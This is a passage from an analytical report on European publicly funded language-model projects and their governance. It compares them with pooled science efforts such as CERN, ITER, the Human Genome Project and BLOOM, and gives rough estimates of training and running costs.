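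10.6 million × 0.20 / 34 ≈ 62,000 examples per language,

and smaller languages probably got far fewer.

The University of Edinburgh, one of the partners, presents EuroLLM as a way to reduce Europe's reliance on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. It does so in one sense, because none of these companies can withdraw EuroLLM's weights, but models from three of the four helped to write or choose its example answers. Ramos and colleagues removed duplicates, badly formatted examples and the step-by-step reasoning in some answers, but they do not describe checking for political refusals of the kind Rager and colleagues found in a model trained on DeepSeek's output. Using several models may have diluted the opinions picked up from any one of them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

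The EuroLLM team did little to correct this with European judgements. It used only supervised fine-tuning, with no preference optimisation afterwards. On the page for the updated 9-billion-parameter base model, the team warns that the model "has not been aligned to human preferences" and may produce harmful or false statements.

Ramos and colleagues report that EuroLLM-22B is competitive with models of comparable size in reasoning, following instructions and translation. They tested it against the Swiss Apertus models, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the American non-profit institute Ai2. The results call for caution because all the models had to answer without reasoning first, which holds back models such as Qwen3 that can do so. Most of the multilingual exams are also translations of English ones, so they test whether the model can answer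 largely American questions in Polish, but measure little of what it knows about Poland. The translation tests are closer to what a European ministry would want from the model. None of the listed tests covers political opinions, moral judgements or refusals.

EuroLLM does much better on openness. The team published the base model, the assistant, its multilingual web data, the post-training examples and the code. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) records a permissive Apache 2.0 licence but no datasheet, the standard form for documenting a dataset's origin. A Greek university that disliked the assistant's answers could read and replace the examples that produced them, then train its own version. That is more than Jais or SEA-LION users can do, and it partly makes up for the way the team chose the original examples.

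### OpenEuroLLM: 20 partners and a long preparation

OpenEuroLLM began in early 2025 to build fully open models for all official EU languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by AMD, co-leads it. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page lists participants in nine countries, including universities, start-ups and the centres that run four of Europe's largest supercomputers. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, is not among them. The EU is contributing €20.65 million, or about €1 million per partner, which pays for a few researchers at each.

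After 13 months, the project had no large model. In its account of the first year, OpenEuroLLM (2026) describes several kinds of preparation instead:

- Some models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens each, let researchers compare languages under the same conditions.
- Other 2-billion-parameter models, trained on 4 trillion tokens, tested how much of each language to include in a larger model.
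- MixtureVitae, a web dataset limited to text with permissive licences, matched or beat popular datasets without that limit, according to the project.
- A shared catalogue of training data, with copies on several supercomputers, saves partners from each downloading and storing the same text.

The project also worked with the EuroLLM team on synthetic training text for languages with too little existing text. The two projects therefore cooperate in some respects, although they build separate models for the same languages.

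The next step was to be an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer", about a third the size of EuroLLM-22B, followed by a larger one. There is no clear sign that the 8-billion-parameter model has been released.

Waiting for computing time caused part of the delay. EuroHPC granted the project more than 10 million GPU-hours only in December 2025, about ten months after the start (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The grant covers LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. These machines do not all use the same make of chip, so the partners had to prepare software that would run on each. This protects the project if one machine is busy or breaks down, but a team with a single computer would have avoided the extra work. In March 2026 the coordinator, Jan Hajič, said that finding enough computing capacity for the final models was still a significant challenge.

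### Single builders and the effect of size

Tilde, a language-technology company in Riga, built a model on its own, with similar public help. In 2024 it was one of four start-ups that won the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing, according to LUMI's announcement. Each had 12 months to build a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Tilde released its 30-billion-parameter model, TildeOpen, in September 2025.

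TildeOpen covers 34 European languages and takes their equality more literally than EuroLLM does. If developers sample text in proportion to what exists, the share of language *i* is

pᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₃₄),

where n is the amount of text in each language. A language with 0.1 per cent of the text gets 0.1 per cent of the training. If they sample every language equally, each gets 1/34, or 2.9 per cent, and the small language gets 29 times as much attention. But the model would then go through the same few Latvian or Maltese pages again and again, and learn less from the much larger supply of German and French. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a compromise in which training alternated between the two ways of sampling, combined with some repetition of scarce text. The company reports good results against other multilingual models that had more training. TildeOpen is a base model, though,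 so whoever wants an assistant has to supply the example answers.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025, three months before EuroLLM-22B. All three institutions are in one country and could use one publicly owned supercomputer.

The Commission's translation department took the simplest approach, training one of Mistral's existing Mixtral models on multilingual text from the EU institutions. It released the result, the EU Institutional LLM, on 16 July 2026. Slator, a translation industry news site, quotes the department describing the model as "a better option for EU topics". The department could do this alone because it already had the text and people who understood it. However, the Mixtral models were more than two years old by then, and the Jais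 team's experience with Llama 2 suggests that newer general models may already do better at everything except EU terminology.

These cases suggest that large consortia are slower, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenEuroLLM had only 2-billion-parameter models after 13 months, whereas Tilde released a model 15 times as large about 15 months after its award. But Tilde had its computing power from the start. OpenEuroLLM also took on extra tasks, such as finding and documenting permissively licensed text, which may save others time. EuroLLM's team, by contrast, used existing web collections and had published smaller models before its 22-billion-parameter one.

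The number of institutions that have to agree before training can start seems to matter more than the number on the title page. EuroLLM has more than a dozen institutions and still released three sizes of model in less than two years, because a few people in Lisbon and Paris could choose the data and the method. OpenEuroLLM has to coordinate four computing centres, several national research groups and companies with their own products. Latam-GPT also fits this pattern. It has dozens of partners but could still train a 70-billion-parameter model because CENIA made the technical choices. Most partners in EuroLLM and Latam-GPT gave up influence so that the work could move faster.

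### EUROPA: one company in the lead

The Commission launched its newest competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, in February 2026 and announced the only winner on 19 June. The winner, EUROPA, is a consortium with a single leader. That leader is Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius, as Trabucchi reports in the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Domyn sells AI to banks and other heavily regulated industries.

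The competition called for a model with capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, trained on European supercomputers, according to the European Commission. Heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the winner receives the resources to develop the model. In return, the model must be openly available. Domyn (2026) says the model will be open source and support all 24 official EU languages.

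The parameter target is less demanding than it sounds. The Commission encourages efficient designs such as a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a few of its many groups of parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, an open Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It passed the Commission's threshold more than a year before the competition opened, and Meta had also published a model with 405 billion parameters by then. Size alone will not make EUROPA a frontier model, because ability also depends on the training text, the post-training and the amount of computing.

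Giving one company the lead should speed up decisions and gives the Commission a single organisation to hold responsible, but it also puts most of the choices about data and behaviour in private hands. An open release would limit the damage if Domyn chose badly, since others could retrain the model. However, few organisations could afford to retrain a model with 400 billion parameters, and many would struggle even to run it. The award was made less than six months ago, so there is little to judge the project by except its aims.

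EUROPA also duplicates other European work, as it is at least the fourth project for the same 24 languages, along with EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and the EU Institutional LLM. The Gulf states run separate programmes partly because they are rivals, whereas in Europe the Commission has funded or run several of the overlapping projects itself. Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which method will work. But OpenEuroLLM was already short of computing power for its final models when the Commission invited applicants to train another model on the same network of machines.

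### EFAI: a laboratory before a model

EFAI pools public computing with private money on a much larger scale. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised an initial €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts total initial funding at over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

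The public contribution is less settled. Paperjam's *IA* notes that each state has yet to fix its exact commitment. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. AI agents wrote that article from a French news report, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is correct, EFAI would receive about ten times as much computing time each year as EuroHPC granted OpenEuroLLM for the rest of its project.

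EFAI is primarily a non-profit research laboratory and may never release a chatbot. Le Fil IA says the laboratory will study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world. It is comparable to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments also share equipment that none would buy alone. Such a laboratory has an advantage over OpenEuroLLM if it can employ researchers in one organisation under a single director, instead of dividing a grant among existing institutes.

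Its governance is still mostly unknown. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The committee can recommend a research plan, but somebody else has to approve it. If the private partners can choose projects or use results before anyone else in return for their €800 million, the laboratory will be less public than its founders suggest. Twenty of the 27 EU members are not founders, and their languages include most of the EU languages with the least text.

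### What "European values" means so far

The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform describes OpenEuroLLM as training models "in alignment with European values and regulations". The project's own page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, more specifically promises models that are truly open, comply with EU rules, and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. For EUROPA, the European Commission similarly promises open availability, European infrastructure and access for people across the Union's languages.

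These are real values, and upholding them involves trade-offs. A team that insists on permissively licensed text gives up data that its competitors use. One that samples 34 languages equally uses computing power on languages with few customers. Publishing the training data exposes mistakes that a company could otherwise hide. But all of these commitments concern how developers make a model and who can use it, not what the model should say when someone asks whether abortion is wrong.

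Compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not go much further. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, publish a summary of their training text and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

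C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For EuroLLM-22B this gives

6 × 22.6 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 5.4 × 10²³,

which is about an eighteenth of the threshold. EUROPA could fall on either side. If it used all 400 billion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵. With 37 billion at a time, as in DeepSeek's V3, it would be only 3.3 × 10²⁴. The strictest legal duties therefore depend partly on an engineering choice, and even those duties are about serious harm and not about opinions.

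There is still a good argument for using law as a statement of values. Elected governments and a directly elected parliament adopted the AI Act, anyone can read it, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. It therefore has more democratic authority than the guide a small team in Qatar wrote for marking Fanar's answers. Laws on hate speech and defamation also rule out some answers. But nobody has given developers the authority to go further and teach a model the "European" view of family or religion.

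A model has to answer many moral questions that European law deliberately leaves to each country. France's constitution guarantees the freedom to have an abortion, while Malta allows abortion only when the woman's life is in danger. Belgium and the Netherlands allow euthanasia, but many other members ban it. The EU treaty lists shared values such as human dignity, freedom, equality and the rule of law, but people on both sides of these debates appeal to them. Giving a different answer in each language would not solve the problem, since French speakers live in several countries and many Maltese people use English.

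If the developers leave such questions open, the model's earlier training determines its answers. EuroLLM's example answers came largely from American and Chinese models, and most were in English, so its opinions may well be less European than its languages. The EU Institutional LLM may have a different bias, because it learned from the EU's own documents, which presumably describe EU policies as the institutions would like people to see them.

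Apertus comes closest to having a value specification. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which draws on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality, consensus and federalism, and used another language model to score answers to controversial questions against it. Because the charter is public, people can object to a particular principle without having to guess what the developers wanted. It was easier to write for one country with an established political culture than it would be for the EU's 27. OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA could write something similar before they train their assistants, but the partners would first have to decide whether the researchers, Domyn, the Commission or the parliaments of the countries where the model will be used may approve it.

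## What CERN, ITER, the Human Genome Project and BLOOM show about pooled science

Governments have shared the cost of large scientific projects since the 1950s, long before seven of them founded EFAI, and the results have varied widely. Four projects are especially useful for judging joint language models. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the three billion chemical letters in human DNA. BLOOM is a language model that more than a thousand volunteers built in 2021 and 2022.

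| Project | What partners contribute | Who takes the main decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Cash, in proportion to national income | A council of member states | Continuous research since the 1950s |
| ITER | Mostly finished components | A council of seven members, each with its own purchasing agency | First operation due 18 years late |
| Human Genome Project | Sequencing by centres that each country funded | Funders and the heads of the largest centres | Finished in 2003, two years early |
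| BLOOM | Volunteers' time, company staff and a French computing grant | Working groups, by consensus | Finished in 2022, overtaken within a year |

### CERN: one site and a common budget

CERN's treaty took effect in 1954, and the organisation now has 25 member states. They pay in cash, and each country's share of the bill is its share of their combined income:

cᵢ = Yᵢ / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₂₅).

CERN bases each member's share of contributions on the country's net national income, averaged over three years. It revised the method in 2009, partly to keep the shares stable from year to year. According to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, members are paying 1.23 billion Swiss francs this year, of which Germany pays 20.4 per cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent. Because CERN holds this money itself, its managers can change a design or move funds between tasks without asking each government for a new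 contribution.

Every member has one vote in CERN's Council, whatever it pays. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to approve the budget. If all 25 vote, 17 are enough. The 17 smallest contributors pay less than 23 per cent of the total, so in theory they could pass a budget that the other eight would mostly have to fund.

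In practice this is unlikely. One safeguard, recorded in CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), was that the Finance Committee could recommend that year's contributions only if two-thirds of the members agreed and those members together paid at least 51 per cent of the total. The Council also tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

The treaty also makes it hard for one government to disrupt the work. Staff may not take instructions from any state, and a director-general runs the laboratory, usually for five years. A member that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote. A member that decides to leave stays in until the end of the following financial year. A country that joins late must help pay for equipment the others have already bought, so it gains little by waiting. The memoranda behind Latam-GPT offer no comparable protection.

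CERN accepts some contributions in kind, meaning parts or work instead of money. University groups around the world built most of the parts for the Large Hadron Collider's detectors. But CERN used its common budget to pay for most of the accelerator, which every experiment depends on.

### ITER: seven members and one reactor

ITER's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, as host, covers almost half the construction cost and the other six share the rest equally, according to ITER (2026). The members contribute little money and mostly deliver components, systems or buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member has a domestic agency that orders parts, usually from the member's own companies. The members agreed in advance how much credit each part would earn, and the member supplying it pays the actual cost.

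In-kind funding helped persuade governments to join ITER, since most of their money goes to their own industry and their companies learn to build parts of a fusion reactor. But it makes the total cost hard to work out. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reported that when the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced the latest delay in 2024, he would not give an overall figure because in-kind funding is so complex.

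When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion and start the machine in 2016. They have since changed the schedule three times. The last column of the table gives the start date for operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that ITER needs to produce large amounts of fusion power.

| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
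|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The latest change to ITER's schedule is less drastic than the middle column suggests. Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports that ITER dropped a brief early test, which Barabaschi called "really rather symbolic", and will start with a more complete machine. The main goal, deuterium-tritium operation, was due in 2035 under the 2016 plan, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, and has slipped by four years.

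The new schedule added €5 billion to ITER's cost. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2006 estimate, because prices have risen and the two may cover different costs, but the increase is still very large.

Much of the recent delay came from the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will contain the hot gas. Workers in France have to weld together its nine sectors, four made by South Korean companies and five by European ones. Some sectors had misshapen edges, which made them difficult to weld. Inspectors also found defects in the thermal shields around the vessel, and workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipes, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's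 timeline*. They also had to lift out a module installed in 2022. Slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, list repairs both to sectors already in France and to one at its European supplier, so the defects affected more than one member's work.

Covid-19 also caused delays, and a single supplier might well have made mistakes on parts that nobody had built before. Splitting the work made the mistakes harder to prevent and correct. Companies on two continents had to learn to make the same difficult object. ITER could not simply order a change, because the domestic agencies held the contracts and their governments would bear much of the extra cost. The vessel also needs every sector. If seven members each have a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all seven do so is only

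0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

ITER has done better since it reorganised. In November 2025 it was slightly ahead of the 2024 schedule and had spent less than planned, according to ITER (2025). It was still working to that schedule in June 2026. Europe delivered its last vacuum vessel sector in October (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Workers installed the seventh of nine tokamak modules in late November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Dividing the work may also hold the members together. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions, and its parts would probably have been slow and expensive to replace.

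Language-model projects also rely on contributions in kind, but a late delivery of text does much less harm than a late reactor part. If Peru's library records had arrived late, CENIA could still have trained Latam-GPT, though the model would have contained less information about Peru. Computing is harder to pool than text. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them all in one place. OpenEuroLLM's time on four different supercomputers is therefore less useful than the same number of hours on one.

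The European Space Agency tries to combine a common budget with benefits for each country's industry. Members pay cash, and the agency has to place contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what it paid. It tracks this with a ratio:

return = share of contract value / share of contributions.

A country that pays 10 per cent of a budget and receives 8 per cent of the contracts has a return of 0.8, and the agency then tries to send it more work. The rule helps governments, especially small ones, justify their contributions at home. But the agency sometimes has to choose a supplier for its nationality when another is cheaper or better, and companies add foreign partners they don't need. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing the rule out. An AI consortium that gives every partner a similar slice of its grant runs the same risk, even without a formal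 rule.

### The Human Genome Project: divided work and shared data

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, and about 20 centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China took part. Each country funded its own centres, without a common budget like CERN's. The centres divided the DNA among themselves, and four large American centres and one in Britain did most of the work.

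In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new DNA sequences of more than 1,000 letters, preferably within a day, and not to patent them. This let the centres check each other's work and avoid repeating it. It also made joining less risky, because no partner could wait until the end and then keep its share of the results to itself.

The agreement became more important in 1998, when the American company Celera announced that it would sequence human DNA in three years and planned to sell access to its database. The public project sped up, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera had used the public data but placed restrictions on its own. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that these restrictions reduced research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 per cent.

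The Human Genome Project's work was easier to divide than ITER's has been, because a centre could sequence one stretch of DNA without waiting for its neighbour, and the project had a common standard for accuracy. Partners in a language model can divide up the collecting and cleaning of text in much the same way, with each taking its own language, but they usually cannot divide up pretraining like this. Latam-GPT's partners divided up the text collection, but without anything like the Bermuda rule on prompt data release.

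### BLOOM: a thousand volunteers and one supercomputer

BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, took inspiration from large scientific collaborations such as those that sequenced the human genome and measured the Higgs boson (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). The project grew out of talks between Hugging Face and the managers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. At the time, private companies owned most large models, and few outside researchers could examine them.

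French research agencies granted the project computing time worth about €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). The final training run took 117 days on 384 Nvidia chips:

384 × 117 × 24 ≈ 1.08 million GPU-hours.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *BLOOM* that the final training run accounted for only about 37 per cent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing. Trial runs, testing and other work caused the rest. A consortium that budgets only for final training will therefore run out of computing time well before it finishes.

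More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published work to only 365 of them. Participants formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, engineering, testing, law and ethics. The groups decided by consensus, which meant addressing every concern raised by people who were affected or had relevant expertise before moving on.

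That was hard to combine with fixed dates on a supercomputer. Two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, and the company often assigned its own staff to help when the volunteers were about to miss a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. Like EuroLLM and Latam-GPT, BLOOM depended on a small group that could act for the larger one.

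Because BigScience never became a legal entity, researchers could join without formal approval from their employers, but the project could not pay them or buy licences for text. When it surveyed participants at the end, most of the 24 who replied wanted more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier.

BigScience participants wrote an ethical charter before they trained BLOOM. They treated some values, such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility, as ends in themselves, and others, such as working across disciplines, as means that members could replace. The charter allows members to hold different values and borrows the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist. Anyone who disagreed with a value had the right to object.

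BigScience's charter covers how people should build and share BLOOM. It gives no guidance on what the model should say about abortion, religion or a disputed border, which probably made the charter easier to agree on. BigScience could avoid those subjects because BLOOM was a base model. The team trained BLOOMZ, the version that follows instructions, mostly on existing datasets for 16 kinds of task, such as translation. A consortium that wants to release a public chatbot would find contested subjects like abortion and religion harder to avoid.

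Speakers of each language had real influence over BLOOM's training text. Any three fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters for each language, whereas EuroLLM's filter came from an English one. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a preference for text chosen by people, but the team took 38 per cent of its text from an existing web collection. English made up about 30 per cent of the total. Around 20 African languages together made up only 0.4 of the 1,610 gigabytes, or 0.025 per cent.

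*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design for a permanent international organisation to look after such text. The text's owners would sign agreements with the institutions storing it, setting out how developers could use it, and local values would take priority in local decisions. BigScience did not have time to set this up fully. It asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and kept its sources separate so that each could have its own conditions. It could publish only 223 of its 498 datasets. Researchers could apply for access to the rest, and *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a way for outsiders to search the collection.

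BLOOM's licence lets people use the model free of charge but forbids 13 kinds of use, and these restrictions also apply to models derived from it. They put some of BigScience's values into legal form, but they govern what users do with the model and don't affect its answers. BigScience would also have struggled to enforce them because it had no legal entity or budget of its own.

### What happened to BLOOM

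BLOOM was a respectable model when it came out in July 2022. Le Scao and colleagues report that it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 on HELM, Stanford's set of English tests, but less accurate than newer models, including Meta's similarly sized OPT. BLOOM summarised text in several languages better than OPT.

BLOOM's results in African languages were uneven. The team compared it with a specialised translation model less than half a per cent of its size, scoring each from 0 to 100 on overlap with human translations. BLOOM scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, against 30.4 for the smaller model, but 20.5 against 26.9 from English into Swahili. It scored only 4.1 from Yoruba into English, so listing a language as supported did not guarantee that its speakers could use the model.

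BLOOM was also too large for the amount of text available. It has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, about two tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb of about 20 comes from research that Google's DeepMind published during the training run. By that rule BLOOM needed

20 × 176 billion ≈ 3.5 trillion tokens,

nearly ten times as many as it got. The run had already started, so all the team could do was add 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

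When BLOOM launched, Hugging Face promised "a living family of models". BLOOMZ followed, but there was no BLOOM 2. In February 2023, about seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta released LLaMA, whose smaller versions were much easier to run than BLOOM. Researchers at Stanford soon turned it into an assistant called Alpaca for about $600. Analytics India Magazine concluded that LLaMA and Alpaca had achieved BLOOM's original aims.

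In a January 2024 blog post, Dufraisse describes people in the field dismissing BLOOM as outdated and quotes one who called its results in production "absolutely terrible". These are anecdotes, but Dufraisse also found its benchmark scores disappointing next to those of Falcon, LLaMA and Mistral. BLOOM's open release allowed some Finnish researchers to continue training it, but nobody had the job of building a successor. The volunteers had other work, and BigScience had no budget for another model.

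### Would a "CERN for AI" work?

The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early call for a "CERN for AI", according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). He wanted a large international laboratory that would do basic research and share its results globally. Two groups of European researchers published open letters proposing their own laboratories, ELLIS and CLAIRE.

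*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a joint AI project in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster, and possibly of chip factories. The project could work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. It could also bring much of the most advanced AI development into one institution, which might make it easier to keep that development safe and secure.

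Language models go out of date faster than physics results, so CERN is a poor guide to how long a pooled model will stay useful. A good measurement of a particle's mass stays useful for decades, and no commercial rival sells a newer one every few months. BigScience took about 18 months to produce BLOOM, and Meta overtook it in less than half that time. A consortium that spends years agreeing on a model, as CERN's members can safely do with an accelerator, may find that a better one is already available for free.

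The Human Genome Project succeeded despite a commercial rival. But a DNA sequence remains useful after it is published, so the public project could share everything without losing its purpose. A laboratory working on the most capable AI might not be able to do that. CERN's treaty excludes military work and requires it to make its results public, while advanced AI has obvious military uses. An AI laboratory could probably publish less the more it was meant to serve security.

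CERN's Council also never needs to vote on a particle's mass, because it is the same in Germany as in Estonia. No such fact settles how a model should answer a question about euthanasia. Members of an AI laboratory could use CERN's voting rules to choose a budget or a supercomputer, but using them for moral questions would let a majority of governments decide what the model tells everyone else.

Supporters of pooling reply that CERN should be compared with a shared laboratory, not with any single model. CERN has lasted while its accelerators have changed many times, and the Proton Synchrotron, which started in 1959, still feeds particles to the Large Hadron Collider. Shared computing, data and staff could likewise outlast a language model.

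Several people who worked on BLOOM took their experience to later language models. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow worked on its architecture and later on Falcon. M Saiful Bari worked on its prompts and became the first author of the ALLaM paper. Pierre Colombo helped to evaluate BLOOM and later worked on EuroLLM. Akiki and colleagues also count at least 16 papers and several follow-up projects, including BigCode, which builds models for programming. But Falcon and ALLaM belong to single states, so some of the expertise from this pooled project went to programmes that are not pooled.

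The case for shared data depends on permissions, and BigScience could publish fewer than half of its datasets. A shared computer can serve many users. *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (GENCI, 2022) reports that the Jean Zay supercomputer was already serving more than 1,000 research projects in 2022. But AI chips become outdated much faster than an accelerator tunnel, so a joint centre has to keep buying new chips. Physicists are cautious about sharing such a centre. The *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025) lists competition for computing time, the cost of moving large datasets, and the political difficulty of running an international facility.

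The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for a permanent institution with a regular cash budget, which BigScience never had. CERN's members together pay more every year than the roughly €1 billion EFAI will start with, and each already knows its share, unlike EFAI's founders.

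## What pooling buys: training costs, shared data and shared base models

A permanent budget like CERN's is worth setting up only if its members want something that none of them can afford alone. Whether a language model is that expensive depends on its size and the amount of training text, which can be used to estimate the cost roughly.

### The price of a training run

As with EuroLLM, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

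An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. A well-run project gets about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations, so

GPU-hours = 6 × N × D / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600).

| | Continued pretraining | Full training, all parameters active | Full training, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion | 37 billion |
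| Tokens | 300 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 15 trillion (assumed) |
| GPU-hours | 87,500 | 25 million | 2.3 million |
| Chip rental | $260,000 | $74 million | $6.8 million |

These prices assume $2.95 an hour for an H100, the 28 November rate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rates vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Rents may soon fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips.

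Latam-GPT's run was almost exactly the size of the continued-pretraining example, and its team put the cost at about $360,000. At the speed assumed here, that is $4.11 per GPU-hour, a believable price for a large cloud provider. But the team's estimate of six days on 128 chips seems doubtful, because at that speed the run would take about 28 days. The 96 chips planned for Arica would need 38 days instead of eight.

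The 400 billion parameters are EUROPA's target. The 15 trillion tokens are a guess based on what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The mixture of experts has roughly the proportions of V3, for which DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so the rule is roughly right.

### What the sum leaves out

The table covers only one successful run. BLOOM's final run caused 37 per cent of the project's emissions. If emissions are a fair guide to computing, a similar project would need 2.7 times the amounts above, or about $200 million for the model with all 400 billion parameters active. Fanar's developers also used more computing than the rule predicts. Even if each of their three copies of Gemma went through all 120 billion tokens, the rule predicts about 40,000 GPU-hours, but they used 75,000.

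For smaller projects, staff cost far more than chips. Thirty people on $80,000 a year each would cost $4.8 million over two years, about 19 times the chip rental for continued pretraining. Data can be expensive too, especially if the team has to scan books, record speech or pay for licences.

Then somebody has to run the finished model for its users. Answering takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model is no longer learning. Suppose a million people each use 5,000 tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. At the same chip speed, that takes

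10⁶ × 5,000 × 2 × 70 × 10⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 490 GPU-hours a day.

Within about six months, the service would use more computing than the continued pretraining did. It would probably need more than this estimate, since an operator has to keep spare chips ready for busy hours.

No government needs partners to rent chips for continued pretraining. Singapore's US$52 million language-model programme could also pay the roughly $18 million for the mixture of experts and its trial runs, but only about a quarter of the $200 million for the model with all its parameters active. India's $1.14 billion AI mission could pay for either. Countries therefore need to pool money for chips only if they are small or medium-sized and want to train a very large model from scratch, and efficient designs are making even that cheaper.

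Getting enough chips at once is often harder than paying for them. A run of 25 million GPU-hours takes about 10,400 chips to finish in 100 days, and would take 11 years on Qatar's 256. Pooling also lets countries share specialists, who are scarce everywhere, and helps them pay for the second and third versions of a model.

### Will a shared model be out of date when it arrives?

A pooled model has to compete with commercial models that keep getting cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam. Less than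 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year. Over the 18 months that BLOOM took, the two studies imply that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between

5^1.5 ≈ 11 and 13^1.5 ≈ 47.

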